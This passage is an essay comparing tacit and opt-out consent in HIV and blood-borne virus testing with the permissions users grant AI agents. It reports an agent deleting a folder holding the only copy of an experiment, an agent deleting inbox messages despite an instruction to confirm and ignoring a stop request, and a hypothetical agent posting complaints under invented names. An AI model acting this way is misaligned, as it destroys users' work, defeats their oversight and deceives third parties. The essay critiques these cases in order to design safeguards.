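Reviewing the outcome could catch both kinds of problem, but only if the user checks more than whether the agent finished the job. In one run Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The project passed its test, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. To catch the deletion, the user would need a full list of what the agent had changed, like the one Zhong and colleagues' system shows.

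Other models can't yet do the review reliably. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in recorded runs, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of them. A much smaller model they trained for this purpose did better, so automated review may improve.

Actions that nobody can reverse have to be reviewed before they are taken. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents working at once, in which each tool saves what it would need to undo a change before making it. External emails and payments can't be undone this way, so the system holds them until the agents ahead in line have finished. The conference organizer's agent could similarly hold its emails until she has checked the rest of its work. In the invoice case, a delay would help only if the user opened the file or the software showed her what was in it.

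## Whether the person could notice, object and speak for everyone affected

A pause before an action protects a person only if she knows about the action and can still refuse it. A patient having blood taken can usually refuse, because she sees the needle coming and can move her arm. Implied consent and nondissent both depend on her noticing and being able to refuse, since staff go by what she does or doesn't do. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, worked out when a failure to object amounts to agreement, although he was writing about whether citizens have consented to their governments.

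### When silence counts as consent

Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented just as fully as if they had said yes, and that they now have to turn up on Tuesday.

He sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. The first three rule out innocent explanations, such as a member being asleep or thinking she still had time to object. The last two rule out cases where someone wanted to object but couldn't. A board that accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring would fail the fourth condition. A chairman who had objectors jailed would fail the fifth, but a member's nervousness about speaking to him would not be enough to fail it.

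| Simmons's condition | Routine blood draw | Agent run watched live | Agent run overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is awake and knows that her consent is at issue | Yes, if the nurse says what is about to happen | Only for actions she can follow | No |
| She has a reasonable time to object and knows how | While the nurse gets ready | Only if the software waits | Only before she goes to bed |
| She knows when that time ends | When the needle goes in | Rarely | Yes, if she starts the run herself |
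| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes | Yes, with a stop button that works | Not while she sleeps |
| Objecting does not cost her extremely dear | Usually | Usually | Usually |

When a patient holds out her arm for a blood test, nobody has to infer her consent from silence. Whether she could notice and object matters more when she just lies there. If the nurse says he is going to take some blood and then ties the band, she has perhaps a minute to object. If he draws blood from a tube already in her arm while she sleeps, she has no chance to object, and whatever permission he has must come from the admission form.

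The fifth condition must be applied carefully in a hospital, because a patient could die if she refuses a test that would have found a dangerous infection. It makes sense to count only the penalties that other people impose for refusing, such as sending her home. Otherwise, no seriously ill patient could consent by silence.

A user watching an agent has less chance to object. If she needs ten seconds to read an action and the agent takes 20 a minute, she misses 14 of them, and her silence about those 14 is not evidence of consent. A short countdown before each action would meet the second and third conditions, because it would give her a set time to object and show when it ends. But 20 countdowns a minute would be no better than 20 approval prompts.

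The conference organizer who leaves her agent running overnight does not meet the first condition, because she is asleep. If the agent posts a question at 3 a.m. and goes ahead ten minutes later without an answer, it has no more permission than it had before. She is more like a patient under anesthesia than one having blood taken. Surgeons agree on the operation with the patient beforehand, and the agent likewise has only the permission she gave it before she went to bed. It cannot rely during the night on the chance that she will be pleased in the morning with something extra it did.

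Simmons is especially critical of John Locke, the 17th-century philosopher, who held that anyone who owned land in a country, or even traveled on its roads, had tacitly consented to its government. Simmons thinks it absurd that a person could give binding consent without intending to. The traveler may owe the government something out of fairness or gratitude, but he hasn't agreed to anything. Software companies come close to Locke's mistake if they change a default and treat continued use as agreement, since a user who keeps working may not have noticed the change.

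### HIV tests and the choice of default

Doctors long required counseling and explicit consent before an HIV test, unlike nearly every other blood test. *Implied Consent for HIV testing in the United Kingdom* accepts that this was appropriate in the 1980s and 1990s, when there was no effective treatment and a positive result was as grim as one for Huntington's disease. Much better drugs arrived in 1996, and critics began to see these requirements as a barrier that left people undiagnosed.

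In *Revised recommendations for HIV testing of adults, adolescents, and pregnant women* (2006), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed that staff tell patients they will be tested for HIV, then test them unless they decline. The CDC considered general consent to medical care sufficient, without a separate written form or compulsory prevention counseling.

A coalition that included civil liberties organizations also wanted more testing, but with written consent and counseling. It called the new guidelines "a clear violation of medical ethics and human rights", according to Relias Media's *HIV testing guidelines meet with praise, criticism*. The American Civil Liberties Union contrasted the passage on general consent with the recommendations' many other statements that all HIV testing must be voluntary. Most of the public seemed less worried. In a 2006 survey cited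 in *New HIV screening guidelines issued*, about 65 percent of American adults said HIV testing should work like screening for any other disease.

Under general consent, patients can decline a test only if staff mention it beforehand. A patient who signed for "tests" at admission can't decline one she doesn't know is planned.

The wording of an offer also affects how many patients accept it. Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2016), in *Patient choice in opt-in, active choice, and opt-out HIV screening*, randomly assigned emergency patients aged 13 to 64 to one of three offers. Staff told the opt-in group that they could ask for a test, asked the active-choice group, "Would you like a test today?" and told the opt-out group, "You will be tested unless you decline." Among the 4,800 patients, the acceptance rate was 38.0 percent for opt-in, 51.3 percent for active choice and 65.9 percent for opt-out (I.M.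 Matters, *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED*, 2016).

Because patients were randomly assigned to the different offers, the figures suggest that at least 15 of every 66 who accepted under opt-out would not have said yes to a direct question. These patients may still have consented. They had been told about the test and how to refuse it, and refusing took one word, so they probably met Simmons's conditions. But their acceptance is weak evidence that they wanted the test. Silence under opt-in is equally weak evidence that patients did not want it, since at least 13 in every 100 would have said yes if asked but did not come forward.

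The staff making the offers knew which one each patient was getting, which could have influenced the results. According to an editorial summarized in I.M. Matters, the opt-in offer was also unrealistic, because few doctors would mention a test without asking whether the patient wanted it. The gap between asking and opt-out is therefore more useful than the larger gap between opt-in and opt-out. The default had less effect on patients at high risk of HIV, perhaps because more of them had already made up their minds.

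Patients don't always accept the default. At a Singapore hospital, 79 percent of eligible patients opted out of HIV testing in 2009 and 2010, according to *Opt-out of Voluntary HIV Testing*, so patients there could evidently refuse. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction* describes an emergency department where acceptance fell from 62.7 to 30.9 percent of offers after a switch from opt-in to opt-out. However, staff had begun offering the test to far more people, and the share of all eligible patients who completed screening hardly changed. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so the fall can't be attributed to the wording.

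An agent's developer makes the same sort of choice. If the agent goes ahead unless the user objects, more actions will go through than if it asks first, and the developer can't treat the increase as proof that users wanted those actions.

### Whether patients knew about the test

In Montoy and colleagues' trial, a person spoke to every patient. English emergency departments can instead rely on posters, leaflets or videos in the waiting room, so staff don't have to mention HIV to the patient. Under NHS England's *Blood borne viruses opt out testing in emergency departments*, when an adult has blood taken, staff should routinely test it for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C unless the person opts out. *Rapid guidance on opt-out blood-borne virus testing* (Chadwick, Palfreeman and colleagues, 2024) quotes a European definition under which consent is "effectively given by allowing someone to draw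 blood from the arm".

NHS Scotland's poster *Routine blood-borne virus (BBV) testing in emergency departments* (2026) tells patients that they will probably be tested for these viruses and asks anyone who objects to speak up when staff take the blood. That is fair notice to someone who reads it. But a woman who arrives by ambulance with chest pain may never see the poster, and if she then holds out her arm, she shows only that she is willing to give blood.

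The official *Public health evaluation of BBV opt-out testing in EDs in England* (2025) covers 34 emergency departments from April 2022 to December 2024. These departments carried out more than seven million tests, with uptake of about 70 percent, according to Pathology in Practice's *Thousands with undiagnosed hepatitis and HIV found in A&E testing*. But uptake counts everyone tested, whether or not they knew about the test, and there is little direct evidence of what patients knew. Chadwick and colleagues found few publications on this form of consent.

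In a survey of 200 emergency patients in Leeds, 83 percent found the HIV testing policy acceptable. Simmons would call this an attitude of approval rather than an act of consent. A patient can approve of the policy and still not know that a laboratory is testing her blood for HIV.

*Client-provider interactions in provider-initiated and voluntary HIV counseling and testing services*, a study in Uganda, compares people who came for an HIV test with patients whose health workers had proposed one. Among the patients whose health workers proposed the test, 91 percent reported being asked whether they agreed, but only 80 percent reported being told they could decline. If a fifth of patients miss this in a conversation, even more could easily miss it on a poster in a crowded waiting room, although the settings are very different.

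Patients can also wrongly believe that they have been tested. Some departments contact only people who need follow-up, so a patient hears nothing if her result is negative, or if staff mislabeled her sample or never sent it. In the latter cases, she may take the silence to mean a negative result. Chadwick and colleagues want ordering systems to add the tests automatically, partly to avoid this.

A spoken reminder when staff take the blood would help patients notice the test and give them an easy chance to refuse. Chadwick and colleagues cite a British study in which both clinicians and the public preferred such a reminder. The reminder need not reduce testing much, if at all. *A scoping review of the acceptability, feasibility and effectiveness* found uptake of 56 to 70 percent where hospitals relied only on displayed information, and 14 to 83 percent where staff also told patients. The ranges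 come from different hospitals, so they can't show which method gets more people tested, but they do show that a hospital can tell every patient aloud and still test most of them.

### Who decides that an act is routine

*Real-world clinical effectiveness and sustainability of universal bloodborne virus testing* describes how a Leeds hospital made HIV testing routine by changing its ordering software. The software pre-selected three virus tests, including the one for HIV, whenever staff ordered a common blood test for a patient aged 16 to 65. The hospital's risk managers agreed to the consent policy. Patients could opt out, but the hospital had made testing the default for those who said nothing.

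Chadwick and colleagues report that the Leeds pilot identified 124 people with HIV, 128 with hepatitis B and 247 with hepatitis C. Most already knew they were infected but were not receiving care. These results justify offering the test widely, but they don't show that any particular patient agreed to it.

The wider policy change involved more people than one hospital's managers. Patient representatives sat on the group that wrote the British guidance, and the American recommendations followed three years of study and debate, according to Relias Media. There was also good reason for the change, since treatment had made a positive result much less dangerous for the patient. But UTMB still treats HIV tests as an exception, so "routine" can mean different things in different hospitals.

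Developers of AI agents mostly decide which actions run without asking the user, and they benefit when their product interrupts people less. They may often decide well, since few users would want to approve every file search. But an action should become routine because mistakes have become rarer or easier to repair, not because users find the approval requests irritating. Similarly, a hospital shouldn't stop mentioning a test because patients find the conversation tedious. Users also need to know when an action has become routine, so that they can set a standing rule that requires their approval for it.

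### Taking permission back

A patient who changes her mind during a blood draw says so, and the nurse takes the needle out. An agent's user can't always stop it this way. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. She had set a condition, noticed the breach and objected, which is about all a patient could do.

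Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced. If the model requests a deletion despite the instruction, the surrounding program carries it out unless the program has its own rule against it. Typing "stop" has the same weakness, because it only adds text for the model to read. It may also come too late if the program has already started a batch of deletions.

This incident shows that an easy way to object isn't enough if the objection has no effect, though one incident can't show how often agents carry on after an objection. A stop button should halt the program itself, and the user should be able to cut off the agent's access from her mailbox settings, so that stopping it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

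Stopping instantly can also cause problems. A patient who tells her dentist to stop drilling still needs the hole filled. If a user stops an agent halfway through moving 300 files, she needs to know which files have moved. The agent should finish or reverse the move in progress so that the file isn't damaged, but it shouldn't move the remaining files.

### Permission passed to other agents

An agent can hand part of its task to other agents, which makes its permission harder to withdraw. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, knowledge of what is happening, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Delegation makes all of these harder to maintain. The user may see only the result of another agent's work, while a different company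 holds the records of how it was done.

Suppose the organizer's agent starts three helpers, and each helper starts three more. Twelve more agents then hold some part of her permission. When she tells the first agent to stop, it has to pass the message to its helpers, and they have to pass it to theirs. If each message gets through and takes effect 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 stop is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. That leaves about a 46 percent chance that at least one agent keeps working, and she might not know it exists.

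If the first agent gave its helpers copies of the access key to her mailbox, those copies would still work after it was shut down. Changing the key would lock out all the helpers, but also any other program that uses it. It would be better to give each helper a separate key that opens only what it needs and expires when the first agent's permission does. Even then, canceling the key wouldn't retrieve the guest list if a helper had already sent it to an outside service.

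Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. A patient who decides on her way home that she doesn't want an HIV test has to reach whoever now has her blood sample. But the sample has her name on it, and the hospital knows which laboratory to call. Jenkins and colleagues treat it as an open question who should have the authority to suspend or revoke approval when an agent is built from several companies' parts. A user who gave permission should at least be able to withdraw it in one place, without tracing every helper herself.

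### People who never agreed

A nurse draws blood from the person who agreed to it. Other people may have an interest in the result, since a positive HIV test can lead to treatment that prevents sexual transmission, but only the patient undergoes the procedure. An agent that sends a message, buys something or changes shared code often affects people who haven't agreed to the action.

Simmons defines consent as giving someone a right to act in an area where normally only the consenting person is free to act. The organizer can give an agent access to her mailbox because it is hers, but she can't give it rights over a speaker's money or reputation. Most messages don't require such a right, because she is free to email a speaker about his session and can have an agent do it for her. A sensible limit is that she can authorize her agent to do to others only what she could rightly do to them herself.

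Suppose a programmer asks an agent to get a correction accepted into an open-source program that many companies use. The maintainer, a volunteer who decides which changes go in, hasn't replied. The agent writes to him again, then complains about the delay under two invented names. These complaints serve the programmer's purpose, and she might not object to them, so they could pass both tests for whether an act goes beyond a broad permission. They still wrong the maintainer, because the programmer had no right to deceive him and so couldn't give the agent permission to do it.

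The maintainer can refuse the change, but he can't object to one agent posing as three people because he doesn't know it is happening. If he gives in, everyone who uses the program receives a change that he might otherwise have examined more carefully.

Defenders of broad permission can reply that people have long sent out assistants with general instructions. A secretary filling a conference program will email dozens of strangers without anyone asking for their consent first. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent needs permission from everyone it contacts, because that rule would stop the secretary too.

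But the secretary works under limits that an agent may lack. She can refuse to write under a false name, and she could be fired or sued for doing so. Under agency law she answers to her employer, and the people she writes to can usually find out who to complain to. She can also write only so many emails in a day, while an agent could contact every speaker in the country in an afternoon. If 500 users each had an agent send the maintainer one polite request, and he spent five minutes on each, he would lose more than 41 hours, even though no user had asked for anything unreasonable.

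Software can identify many of the actions that need extra care. Yan's labels for agents' tools include whether a tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. In a test on 100 unfamiliar tools, a model agreed with human reviewers about this 87 percent of the time. But the model judged only the tools' descriptions, so although it could recognize that an email tool reaches other people, it couldn't distinguish an email confirming a session time from one containing a threat.

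An agent writing to outsiders should therefore say whom it is acting for, and the software should limit how many people it can contact before asking the user again. The agent should also respect an outsider's refusal. If the maintainer turns down the correction, the agent should stop contacting him and tell the programmer, who can decide whether to write to him herself.
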